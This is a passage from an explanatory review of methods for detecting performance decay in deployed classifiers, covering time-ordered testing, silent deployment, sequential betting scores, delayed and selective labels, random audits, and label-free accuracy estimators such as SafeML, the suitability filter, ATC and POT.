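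Language models make it harder to keep later knowledge out of a test. The researchers excluded them because a model trained on recent text already contains information about past flaws that nobody can remove. The same problem may affect *Moirae* (2026), which trained conventional malware detectors on apps from 2011 to 2016 and compared them with a system of AI agents that received no such training. One conventional detector's accuracy fell from 92.5% in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021, while the agents' accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. If the models behind the agents were trained on text written after 2021, they may already have contained information about the malware in the test. Even so, the agents' recall had fallen to about 77% by 2021.

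### Ageing or harder cases?

A falling score can mean that the classifier is out of date, or that the cases have become harder for any classifier. In a 2026 workshop paper, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, try to separate the two. They write A(t, τ) for the accuracy of a model trained on period t and tested on period τ, and compare it with a model trained on the test period itself:

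g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ), capped at 1

They call this the temporal transfer ratio and define two more metrics using the same comparison. The temporal adaptation score divides the old model's average accuracy over several later periods by the average accuracy of models retrained for each of those periods. The stability horizon is the largest h for which g(t, t + h) is at least some tolerance δ.

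A fourth metric, the drift horizon, adds up deviations from the model's original accuracy, ignoring those smaller than ε:

S_h = max(0, S_{h−1} + |A(t, t + h) − A(t, t)| − ε), starting from S₀ = 0

The drift horizon is the first h at which S_h exceeds a limit λ.

In one experiment, models classified the sex of students in American school portraits from 1930 to 2013. One model, for the period around 1970, was about 99% accurate on portraits from that period and 77% accurate on later ones. Its adaptation score was about 90%, which implies that retrained models would have averaged about 86% on the later portraits. About 13 points of the 22-point drop therefore came from the later portraits being harder to classify, and the other 9 came from the model's age.

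This is useful for deciding whether to retrain, but a railway also needs the absolute miss rate, because a detector that misses 30% of obstacles is unacceptable even if a newer one would miss almost as many.

The stability horizons are less convincing. In a second experiment, on satellite images, a model updated with each year's data had an average horizon of 5.1 years. But the researchers set δ at 0.6, so a model could lose 40% of the achievable accuracy and still count as stable. The horizon is also defined as the last acceptable year, even if the model failed in an earlier one.

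Most models had a drift horizon of about six years, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit to adaptation. Their data extended only six years ahead, and they entered a 7 whenever they detected no drift. Eight of the ten values for the updated model are 7s, so its average of 6.4 mostly reflects the length of the test.

### Silent deployment

Old records can't show whether the classifier will receive the same data in service. Developers can find out with a silent deployment, in which the classifier runs on live cases but nobody sees or acts on its outputs. A railway could install the detector on trains with drivers, leave it disconnected from the brakes, and later compare its outputs with what was on the track.

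Hospitals do this fairly often. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how developers at Duke University's health system test a model on past patients, then, if possible, on a more recent group, and then silently on live data. The silent trials of infection prediction and breast screening described earlier revealed problems with a data pipeline and a threshold, and other trials have revealed larger problems.

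*The silent trial* reports on a model for patients with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on past data but 0.50, no better than guessing, on live data in a first trial. After the researchers revised it, its AUC was 0.85 on the first trial's data and 0.91 in a second trial. The 0.91 is better evidence because the first trial's data had guided the revision.

In *DEPLOYR*, Stanford researchers ran 12 classifiers that predict laboratory results on live patient data, without showing clinicians the predictions. The AUC was generally several percentage points lower than on past data. One likely reason is that the hospital's database showed some information as available at the time of prediction when it was not yet available live. A time-ordered split of the same database would contain the same error.

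Silent deployment also measures the current prevalence. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* found that 10.1% of live cases were positive, compared with 20.3% in the test set. For a classifier with 90% recall and 95% specificity, that change would reduce precision from 82% to 67%.

Silent trials are limited by their size and length. The COVID-19 trial collected 375 examinations in about a month, of which 38 were positive. Even a classifier that caught all 38 could have a true miss rate of up to 7.6%, and a trial in May and June can't show how the classifier performs in winter. Longer trials can detect gradual changes. *From prediction to practice* spent 13 months following a model that predicts missed scan appointments, and found an AUC of 0.61, down from 0.65. The model relied most on whether staff had left the reason for the appointment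 blank, which they were doing less and less often.

### When the future differs from the past

A time-ordered test predicts future decay only if the world keeps changing in the same way. On one dataset tested by Chow and colleagues, a detector called RAMDA had yearly AUTs of 0.75, 0.81 and 0.77. A developer would reasonably have expected about 0.78 the following year, but the result was 0.59. The forecast for MalScan would have been off by even more in the other direction, as its AUT jumped to 0.83. Three years of results were not enough to forecast the fourth for either detector, although forecasts for Drebin would have been closer.

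Old data also can't show how attackers will adapt to a new detector, because the people who wrote the malware in the dataset had never encountered that detector. It may therefore decay faster after release than it did in tests on old data.

Rare dangers may also be missing from the data. A hospital that tested a sepsis model on records from 2014 to 2019 would have learned nothing about how well the model would work during a pandemic. An event that happens once every ten years on average has a 61% chance of not occurring in a given five-year period. If it is missing from the records, no way of splitting them can show how the classifier would perform when it happens.

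## How can error rates be tracked when true labels arrive?

Operators of a deployed classifier can estimate its current error rate from cases whose true labels become known. For example, railway staff might review the detector's recordings, and a hospital learns from later tests which patients had sepsis. The simplest way to use these labels is to recompute the confusion matrix over a moving window, such as the latest 1,000 cases, and plot recall and precision over time.

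### Choosing a window

At 5% prevalence, a window of 1,000 cases holds only about 50 positives. If the true recall is 90%, the measured recall is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Accuracy measured over short windows can also be noisy. The tidymodels programming tutorial *Monitoring model performance over time using slider* simulates a classifier with roughly 115 cases in each two-week window. Accuracy was 76.5% in one window, 81.3% in the next and 75.2% in a later one, all months before the simulated change meant to reduce it.

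Error rates measured over longer windows fluctuate less but take longer to show a change. Suppose the train's detector makes 1,000 decisions a week with a miss rate of 10%, and staff label every decision. The railway raises an alarm if a window contains so many misses that chance alone would produce them less than 5% of the time.

| Window | Positives | Misses needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm at a 15% miss rate | Chance at 20% |
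|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50 | 10 | 21% | 56% |
| 10 weeks | 500 | 62 | 96% | almost 100% |

The last two columns assume that the whole window comes from after the change. Just after the miss rate jumps to 20%, the ten-week window still holds mostly older cases. Its expected number of misses rises from 50 by only five a week, so it takes about two and a half weeks to reach 62. The one-week window has a better than even chance of raising an alarm after the first week, but it usually won't raise one if the miss rate rises only to 15%.

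### A year of weekly tests

Checking every week creates another problem. If the railway runs 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level and the detector never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

The one-week rule in the table is a little stricter than a 5% weekly false-alarm rate, because an unchanged detector reaches 10 misses in only 2.5% of weeks. The rule would still raise at least one false alarm in about 72% of years.

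Using overlapping windows reduces the problem of false alarms from repeated tests but doesn't remove it. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated 81 tests on a growing sample, from the first 20 observations to the first 100. At least one test gave a false alarm in 23% of the simulations, compared with 98.4% for 81 independent tests. They also note that a method with one false alarm per 100 observations may look good in a short experiment and be useless on a long data stream.

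The railway could divide the 5% among the 52 tests, which would raise the one-week threshold from 10 misses to 14. But the weekly chance of noticing a doubled miss rate would fall from 56% to 11%, and an alarm would take nine weeks on average. Each test also ignores the evidence from earlier weeks. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) found in simulations that corrections of this kind gave looser bounds than sequential methods, which are designed for continuous checking.

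### A betting score

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a sequential method based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets, on each positive case, that the detector's miss rate is above a limit c. Write ℓ = 1 for a miss and ℓ = 0 for a detection. Each case multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(ℓ − c), so after t cases the score is

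Mₜ = (1 + λ(ℓ₁ − c)) × … × (1 + λ(ℓₜ − c))

The number λ sets the size of the bet. It must be at least 0 and below 1/c, so that the score can't become negative. The operators raise an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the highest chance of a false alarm they will accept.

If the true miss rate p is at or below the limit c, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(p − c), which is at most 1. The gambler therefore can't expect to make money, however long the game lasts. Ville's inequality (1939) then guarantees that the probability of the score ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose α is 0.05 and many railways run the same monitor, each stopping when its score reaches 20. If more than 5% of them reached 20, their scores alone would bring the average above 1, which is impossible. The guarantee covers the whole life of the monitor, so the operators can check the score after every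 case.

Suppose the limit is 10%, λ is 1 and α is 0.05. Each miss multiplies the score by 1.9 and each detection multiplies it by 0.9. If the true miss rate has risen to 20%, ten positives will typically include two misses, and the score grows by a factor of 1.9² × 0.9⁸, or about 1.55. The average growth per positive case, on a logarithmic scale, is

0.2 ln 1.9 + 0.8 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.044

The score takes ln 20 / 0.044, or about 68 positive cases, to reach 20. At 5% prevalence, that means about 1,360 decisions if staff label every one. The true average is slightly higher because the last miss usually carries the score past 20, but it is still below 83 positives.

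The choice of λ matters most for small changes. The score grows fastest when λ = (p − c)/(c(1 − c)), so λ = 1 is the best choice when the miss rate is 19%.

| True miss rate | Positives until the alarm, λ = 1 | Positives until the alarm, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | may never alarm | 1,425 |
| 15% | 446 | 245 |
| 20% | 68 | 67 |
| 30% | 25 | 19 |

Nobody knows the true miss rate in advance, so Timans and colleagues use the average and variance of earlier losses to recalculate λ before each case. The guarantee still holds as long as λ depends only on past cases.

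The guarantee allows cases to be dependent and to come from different distributions, as long as the chance of missing the next positive is no higher than the limit, whatever has happened so far. Consecutive video frames break this condition, so the railway should count each encounter with an obstacle as one case, instead of counting each image.

A long period of good performance can also delay the alarm. With λ fixed at 1, a detector that misses 5% of its first 100 positives will typically have a score of about 0.001. If the miss rate then jumps to 20%, the alarm takes about 222 further positives instead of 68. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1 can reduce this delay, but Cao (2026) proves in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* that such a score has a weaker guarantee. With an alarm threshold of A, an acceptable classifier runs for at least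 A cases on average before a false alarm. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms would be at least 20 weeks apart on average, and the score would take about 157 positives to detect a miss rate of 20%.

### Harmful and harmless changes

Cao gives an example of why a monitor should measure errors instead of detecting any change in the data. Inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed by similar amounts from those in California, where an income classifier had been trained. But the classifier's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

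Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test to raise an alarm only for harmful changes. They first compute an upper confidence bound U on the error rate in the original test data. As labels arrive, they compute a lower confidence bound Lₜ on the error rate since release, using a method that keeps the bound valid at all times simultaneously. They raise an alarm when

Lₜ > U + ε

where ε is the increase that the operators will tolerate. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

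The size of the original test set matters in this comparison. With 50 misses in 500 test positives, the upper bound on the detector's original miss rate is 13.0%, so with a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on its current miss rate must pass 18%. If the true rate has become 20%, even an ordinary confidence bound would need more than 1,500 new positives to pass that threshold. With 500 misses in 5,000 test positives, it would need about 370. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that operators can use a fixed limit instead, which avoids this problem.

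One experiment tested a network trained on clean handwritten digits on distorted ones, tolerating a rise of 10 percentage points in its error rate. Only moving the digit within the picture consistently exceeded that tolerance, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person. Another experiment added three levels of fog to small photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently raised the error rate enough to justify an alarm. The test can therefore distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, at least when the changes are artificial and the labels arrive promptly.

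When the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error since release, which can respond very slowly. If the detector misses 10% of obstacles for a year and then 20%, the average takes another year to reach 15%. That delay may be acceptable for an operator who has promised a limit on total harm, but it is too long for one who has to decide whether to keep running trains.

Timans and colleagues test the current error rate against a fixed limit instead. In one experiment, a classifier had to recognise a kind of image it had never been trained on, and the share of these images rose every 200 steps. The error limit and the allowed false alarm probability were both 10%. Comparing the average error with the limit gave fast warnings but too many false alarms. The methods with a guarantee kept false alarms within the allowed 10% but took longer to give a warning, and the betting score was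 generally the fastest of them. The results were similar for satellite images from later years and for the gradual wear of a ship's gas turbine. Shorter windows made the score react faster but also made it more sensitive to a few misleading cases.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests a different hypothesis, that nothing has changed. For each labelled case, the monitor calculates how badly the model's prediction fits the true label and ranks the result among those for earlier cases. The rank gives a number p between 0 and 1, and every value of p is equally likely if the hypothesis is true. The monitor then multiplies its score by 1 + e(p − 0.5), where e is −1 for a bet on small values of p, 1 for a bet on large values and 0 for no bet. Ville's inequality again limits false alarms.

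A score like this would react to any change, so when the inputs shift, Prinster and colleagues give more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. If a hospital begins to see more young adults, for example, the monitor compares new patients mainly with earlier young adults. A second score, based only on the inputs, is used to determine when this weighting should begin. Comparing the two scores can also suggest a cause. If both rise, the inputs have probably moved too far for the weights to correct. If only the main score rises, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed, which is called concept drift.

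The researchers compared the number of cases each method needed to detect concept drift:

| Data | Weighted score | Podkopaev and Ramdas | Weighted score, with restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, the weighted score was more than three times as fast, but most of this advantage disappeared when both methods restarted. The models also predicted quantities, not classes. The score can rise even when errors become smaller. In one experiment, the unweighted version raised an alarm after a change that made the predictions more reliable. A railway could use such a score to find out why performance changed, but it would still need to test separately whether the miss rate exceeds a limit.

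### When labels are expensive

If the railway can label only a random 1% of decisions, it will need about 136,000 decisions to collect the 68 positives in the betting example. At 1,000 decisions a week, that will take more than two and a half years.

Cao proposes using the inputs, which can be observed without labels, to decide when to request labels. The monitor requests very few labels until the inputs look different, then requests all of them, and raises an alarm only if the labels show too many errors. On the income task, with a normal budget of 0.2% of labels, this method detected harmful shifts after about 1,200 to 2,200 decisions on average. The best of three schemes that ignored the inputs took at least 12 times as long.

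The method works poorly when errors increase but the inputs stay the same. In that experiment, 458 of 500 runs had raised no alarm after 200,000 decisions. Adding some labelling that didn't depend on the inputs reduced that number to four. A harmless change can instead cause too much labelling. In DC, where the classifier had improved, the monitor queried more than 99% of the labels, so an operator who had budgeted for 0.2% might run out of money.

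Another approach is to let a second model supply most of the labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate in two parts:

(error against machine labels, on unlabelled cases) + (error against true labels − error against machine labels, on labelled cases)

The second part corrects for the second model's mistakes, so the estimate is right on average even if that model is poor. In an image experiment with one true label for every 15 machine labels, the error rate passed its limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, while a method that used only true labels raised one at step 800. A method that used only machine labels raised no alarm in the period studied. The gain is modest, and the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for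 a system that would stop trains.

### Late and missing labels

All these methods assume that the labels represent the cases the classifier handles. But many labels arrive late. Banks may learn about fraud only after a dispute, and about a default months after granting a loan. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), the measured error rate is correct but out of date if neither the delay nor which labels arrive depends on the classifier's decision or the true label, and can be biased otherwise.

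Cancer screening has the second problem. Doctors can confirm a flagged cancer with a biopsy within weeks, but a missed one may not come to light for years. Recall for recent patients therefore starts near 100% and falls as the misses appear, even if the classifier stays the same. A hospital can avoid this by calculating recall only for patients screened long enough ago, but this delays every alarm by at least that long.

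Other labels never arrive. Lenders learn whether an applicant would repay only if they grant the loan, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists similar gaps in admissions, health care and criminal justice. A railway that reviews only the detector's alarms has the same problem. In the 10,000-case example, it would find the 450 hits and 475 false alarms but none of the 50 misses. If the miss rate doubled to 20%, hits would fall to 400, but precision would drop only from 48.6% to 45.7%. A betting score for misses would never rise, because the railway would never record a miss.

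Interventions also remove labels. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann et al., 2022) studies models that predict patients' outcomes under standard care. Extra treatment can change those outcomes, so hospitals could monitor the models using only patients who don't receive it, but these patients mostly have low predicted risk.

Suppose doctors treat 80% of the 925 flagged patients, chosen at random. Of the 185 flagged patients left untreated, 90 fall ill, as do 50 unflagged patients. Recall among the untreated is therefore 90/140, or 64%, although the classifier's true recall is 90%. If doctors later trust the classifier more and treat 90% of flagged patients, measured recall falls to 47%, and a monitor would raise a false alarm. Precision among the untreated is 48.6% in both cases.

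Feng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring how often untreated patients with a given prediction fall ill. This gives valid results if, among patients with the same prediction, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have fallen ill, or if any bias from that choice stays constant over time. The researchers applied the method to a calculator for the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm for a frozen version of the calculator during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version they kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

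Both conditions can fail. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery anyone can observe. Those decisions depend on the same judgments the model is supposed to support, and perhaps on things doctors notice at the bedside but don't record. The method also becomes slow if doctors treat almost everyone the model flags, because few patients with high predictions go untreated.

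### Labelling what would have happened

When an intervention changes the outcome, engineers can sometimes reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a procedure for doing this with a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They use the resulting counts to study how confident such data can make us in the software's reliability.

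1. Each time the monitor makes a decision, the car records the decision, the inputs, the software version and the driving conditions.
2. The assessors set a rule for the right answer in advance, without using the monitor's own score. For example, intervening is right only if continuing would have broken a stated safety condition.
3. If no intervention changed what happened next, they apply the rule to the recorded events. This gives a factual label.
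4. If the monitor intervened, they use the data from before the intervention to simulate what would have happened otherwise, including how other road users might have responded. This gives a counterfactual label.
5. They compare each decision with its label and count the results separately for each set of driving conditions.

In an invented log, the monitor intervenes when the car is travelling at 14.8 metres a second, 22.4 metres behind an object and closing at 7.3 metres a second. The simulation shows that continuing would have been safe, so this is a false alarm. Two decisions later, the monitor lets the car continue with the object 20.9 metres away. Later events show that the monitor should have intervened, so this is a miss.

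The fourth step is needed because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. But it makes precision depend entirely on the simulation, because every hit and every false alarm follows an intervention. Assessors can label misses more reliably, since they can usually rely on what actually happened. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that counterfactual labels depend on the model used to produce them, but they leave this uncertainty out of their calculations.

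### Random audits

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to label a random sample of cases regardless of the classifier's decision. Suppose the railway reviews all 925 alarms and a random 10% of the 9,075 unflagged cases. It should find about five of the 50 misses, and multiplying that count by ten gives an estimate of the total. The estimate is unbiased but rough, with a 95% margin of about 42 misses either way, so recall could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 98%.

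The railway can get a more precise estimate with the same amount of work by reviewing more of the doubtful cases. If 1,000 of the unflagged cases have scores just below the threshold and contain 40 of the misses, it could review half of them and 5% of the rest. Each miss found in the first group then counts as two, and each miss found in the second counts as 20. The margin of error shrinks to about 30 misses. Every unflagged case still needs some chance of being reviewed, because the detector could give a very low score to a new kind of obstacle.

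Withholding an intervention at random might endanger people, unlike reviewing a recording at random. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that some teams wanted to withhold the system's intervention from a random group of cases to observe the outcomes, but compliance rules or the likely business losses stopped them. A hospital would have even stronger reasons not to withhold sepsis treatment from patients it believes to be at risk.

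Audits work best when reviewers can find the true label in the input. For example, a reviewer can see a fallen tree in a recording whether or not the train braked. For a sepsis model, reviewing more records can uncover cases that doctors overlooked, but it can't show whether a treated patient would have developed sepsis without treatment.

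## What can be inferred when no true labels arrive?

Operators often have to judge a classifier before any true labels arrive, using only its inputs and outputs. When they do, they often confuse three questions: whether the inputs have changed, whether accuracy has fallen, and whether a particular output is wrong.

The images and the detector's accuracy can change independently. After heavy snow, almost every image will look unlike the training images, but the detector may still find fallen trees as well as before. If the railway changes what it counts as an obstacle, accuracy can fall while the images stay the same. Neither stable inputs nor stable accuracy shows that the detector's latest output is right, because a detector that works as it did in testing still misses one obstacle in ten.

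A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether a single output is correct. Ackerman and colleagues cite an example in which a classifier correctly labelled a picture of a panda with about 60% confidence. After someone added noise to the picture, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with above 99% confidence.

### Measuring how far the inputs have moved

In 2020, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, in *SafeML*, proposed a monitor that works with any classifier:

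1. During training, developers take trusted, labelled examples and store the distribution of each feature, such as brightness, for each class.
2. In use, the monitor collects a buffer of live inputs. Their true classes are unknown, so it sorts them by the classifier's outputs.
3. For each class, it measures the distance between the stored distributions and the live ones.
4. If the distance is small, the system continues to rely on the classifier. If it is slightly too large, the system collects more data. If it is much too large, a person or a backup system takes over.

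One of the distances SafeML uses is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance. Write F(x) for the share of values that are at most x, which is called the cumulative distribution function. The KS distance is the largest gap between two such functions:

D = max |F_train(x) − F_live(x)|, taken over all x

Suppose five training images have brightness values of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and five live images have values of 10, 20, 25, 45 and 65.

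| Brightness x | Training images at or below x | Live images at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 25 | 0% | 60% | 0.6 |
| 30 | 20% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 45 | 40% | 80% | 0.4 |
| 70 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The largest gap is at 25, so D is 0.6. Two groups of five from the same source differ by at least this much about 36% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of a change. Larger buffers reduce this noise. If the training distribution is known almost exactly, chance alone produces a KS distance above 0.34 in 5% of buffers of 15 images, and above 0.12 in 5% of buffers of 120.

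Even a large buffer may not reveal that a detector has begun to miss more obstacles. In the 10,000-case example, if the miss rate doubled, the 9,125 unflagged images would include 100 missed obstacles. If the other images stay the same, those 100 can't raise any feature's KS distance for that group above 0.011. Chance alone produces a distance above 0.014 in 5% of groups that large.

SafeML also compares each feature separately, so it can fail to detect changes in how features combine. Suppose two features are each high half the time, and always at the same time in training. If one is now high only when the other is low, every KS distance can still be zero.

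### From distance to accuracy

Aslansefat and colleagues use these distances to estimate accuracy as well as to detect change. Their argument starts with two equally common classes and a classifier that splits them at a threshold T on one feature. If F_low and F_high are the cumulative distributions of the classes below and above the threshold, the error rate is

½ [1 − (F_low(T) − F_high(T))]

The paper omits the factor of one half. At the best threshold, the difference in the inner brackets is the KS distance between the two classes, so a larger distance means fewer errors. SafeML instead measures the distance between training and live data for the same class, and treats a larger distance as a sign of more errors. That may often be true, but it doesn't follow from the formula because the formula doesn't involve live data. If fallen trees began to look darker and stood out better from the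 track, SafeML's distance would grow while the error rate fell.

The benchmark results also give reason for caution. One dataset, XOR, has two classes that no straight line can separate. The table compares accuracy estimated from the KS distance with the lowest true accuracy in ten rounds of testing:

| Classifier | Estimated accuracy | Lowest true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 77% | 51% |
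| Decision tree | 93% | 99% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93% | 97% |
| Support vector machine | 93% | 98% |
| Random forest | 93% | almost 100% |

The estimates correctly ranked the linear classifier last, but they overstated its accuracy enough to make it look tolerable when it was little better than guessing. An estimate based on another distance put its accuracy at 99%. On a dataset of concentric circles, the KS estimate for the linear classifier was again off, by 33 percentage points, while the estimates for three of the other four classifiers were off by less than two. The largest errors were therefore for the weakest classifier, which is the one a safety engineer would most need to be warned about.

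These experiments didn't test change over time, because Aslansefat and colleagues split the datasets at random, as they did with another dataset of attacks on computer networks. In a separate demonstration on the network data, they compared successive windows of 1,500 records with normal traffic, and the distance generally changed when an attack began. This shows that the traffic had changed, but a classifier might still have recognised the attack correctly.

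### Traffic signs and the choice of threshold

*Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) extended the method and applied it to German traffic signs. The classifier recognised 43 kinds of sign with about 98% accuracy. The researchers compared images pixel by pixel in three colours, which gives 2,700 distances per kind of sign. They calculated a p-value for each distance by repeated resampling and kept only the distances with p-values below 0.05. Even if nothing has changed, about 135 of the 2,700 distances will pass this filter on average.

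They compared estimated and true accuracy for five signs that matter for safety. The Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the area between the two cumulative curves, gave the closest estimate in most cases. Another distance was closer for the "crossroads" sign, and an existing method based on a lower confidence limit did better for the "yield" sign. Without the p-value filter, the Wasserstein estimate did not track changes in true accuracy.

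The buffer held 15 images. The classifier recognised 435 of 450 images of the 60 km/h sign, so it would make an average of one mistake in every two buffers of that sign. A distance calculated from the whole buffer can't show which image the classifier got wrong.

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, note that SafeML had no rule for choosing the buffer size or the threshold. They used power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For a simulated car, the test needed 91 frames, which they increased to 120, or four seconds of driving. Successive frames are nearly identical, so 120 of them contain less information than the calculation assumes. A train at 120 km/h would also travel 133 metres while the buffer filled.

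To set the threshold, Farhad and colleagues measured how far misclassified examples were from the training data. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the average KS distance was 0.083 for misclassified examples and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. But they tested the threshold by comparing batches in which all 120 frames were misclassified with batches in which 80% were classified correctly. A monitor that separates those extremes might still miss a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%. The separation was also much worse for simulated drivers who ignored speed limits and signs. It was complete on real traffic signs, but most of the mistakes there involved a kind of sign that had been left out of the training data.

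According to *Q-SafeML* (2025), SafeML is one of the few techniques cited in DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, but choosing SafeML's threshold remains difficult. Researchers have built SafeML into risk models of whole systems, as in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025).

### The suitability filter

A newer method tests directly whether accuracy has fallen too far. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, start with a margin m, the largest drop in accuracy that the user will accept. The filter then works as follows:

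1. For each input, it computes twelve signals from the classifier's outputs, such as the highest class probability and the gap between the two highest scores.
2. Using a separate labelled dataset, the developers fit a logistic regression that converts the signals into a probability that the prediction is correct.
3. They calibrate these probabilities, so that about 80% of the predictions with an estimated chance of 80% really are correct.
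4. The filter averages the probabilities over the test set and over the live data, and tests whether the live average is at most m lower.

The last step is a non-inferiority test. Most statistical tests start by assuming that nothing has changed, so a small sample tends to produce no alarm. This test starts by assuming that accuracy has fallen by more than m, and the live data have to provide evidence against that. Write μ for an average estimated probability, s for its standard deviation and n for the number of cases. The test statistic is

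t = (μ_live + m − μ_test) / √(s²_test/n_test + s²_live/n_live)

The filter outputs "suitable" if t is large enough and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose the averages are 0.90 on 2,000 test images and 0.89 on 2,000 live images, both standard deviations are 0.2, and m is 0.03. Then t is about 3.2, above the 1.65 needed at the 5% level. With only 100 live images, t would be about 1.0 and the filter would output "inconclusive".

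The largest experiment used satellite images showing 62 kinds of building and land use. The researchers trained classifiers on images from 2002 to 2012 and tested the filter on images from various regions and years up to 2017, with m set to zero. Accuracy fell by more than 3 percentage points in about 8,400 of the almost 29,000 trials, and the filter did not output "suitable" in any of those 8,400.

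A filter that always output "inconclusive" would have achieved the same, so the other trials matter too. When accuracy on the live data was more than 3 points higher than on the test data, the filter output "suitable" over 80% of the time, and above 6 points it always did. Between these extremes it made some mistakes in both directions. The trials also overlap heavily, because they combine three trained models and 210 ways of dividing the labelled data with only 46 sets of live images, some of which share images, so the result is much weaker evidence than 8,400 independent successes would be.

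The choice of signals can matter a great deal. A filter that used only the standard deviation of the classifier's raw scores wrongly output "suitable" for 17% of unsuitable datasets from the training period and 81% of those from later years.

Pouget and colleagues prove that the chance of wrongly outputting "suitable" is at most 5%, or whatever level the user chooses, if three conditions hold. The cases must be independent, the estimated probabilities must satisfy the test's assumption of a normal distribution, and the user must correct the margin for calibration errors:

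m′ = m + δ_test − δ_live

Here δ is the amount by which the average probability exceeds the true accuracy. If the filter overestimates live accuracy by 2 points but estimates test accuracy correctly, a margin of 3 points shrinks to 1. In the example above, t then falls from 3.2 to zero. Measuring δ_live requires labels from live data, so the researchers advise developers to collect a small labelled sample regularly. They did not correct for δ in the main experiments, where the filter often overestimated live accuracy. The overestimate grew by less than accuracy fell, so large drops were still easy to detect.

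The filter is less informative about single outputs. On the satellite images, it was right 77.5% of the time about whether a particular prediction was correct. The researchers say the method addresses average performance, not safety-critical uses that require good performance in every case.

The filter can also fail to detect rare dangers, because it tracks accuracy. At a prevalence of 5%, a rise in the train detector's miss rate from 10% to 70% would lower its accuracy by only 3 points, so a filter with a 3-point margin could correctly classify that detector as suitable.

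### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods estimate the current accuracy itself. The simplest uses the average confidence of the outputs as the estimate, so an average confidence of 93% gives an estimated accuracy of 93%. This works only if the confidences stay calibrated on live data.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If a classifier has an error rate of 5% on labelled data, ATC finds the confidence level below which 5% of those cases fall. If 9% of live cases fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 9%. The method doesn't need the confidences to be accurate, but it does need the share of cases below that level to keep matching the error rate.

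ATC's estimates differed from the true accuracy by about 1 to 3 points, on average, for rebuilt versions of ImageNet and for satellite images from later years. When the live images showed new varieties of familiar classes, the estimates were off by an average of 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset, compared with 22 to 30 points for average confidence.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, on radar, in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. They used 71 recordings of ships and buoys off the Chinese coast, made at hourly intervals and each about a minute long. They trained each of eight detectors on data from one recording and estimated its error rate on the other 70. In rough seas, the detectors were often confident and wrong, so average confidence and ATC both greatly underestimated their error rates.

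Their alternative, called POT, compares the detector's outputs with the class shares in the labelled data. Suppose 20% of the labelled readings contained a ship. In rough seas, the detector outputs "ship" for 60 of 100 readings and "no ship" for 40, each with 99% probability. Its average confidence implies an error rate of 1%. POT matches the 100 outputs to 20 "ship" labels and 80 "no ship" labels so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. At least 40 "ship" outputs must then be matched to "no ship" labels, with a mismatch of 0.99 each. The average mismatch over all 100 outputs gives an estimated error rate of about 40%. A variant called TPOT uses the share of outputs whose mismatch is above a threshold, so extreme values have less influence.

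| Method | Average error of estimate, two classes | Average error of estimate, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 points | 38.3 points |
| ATC | 27.1 points | 31.8 points |
| POT | 3.8 points | 9.5 points |
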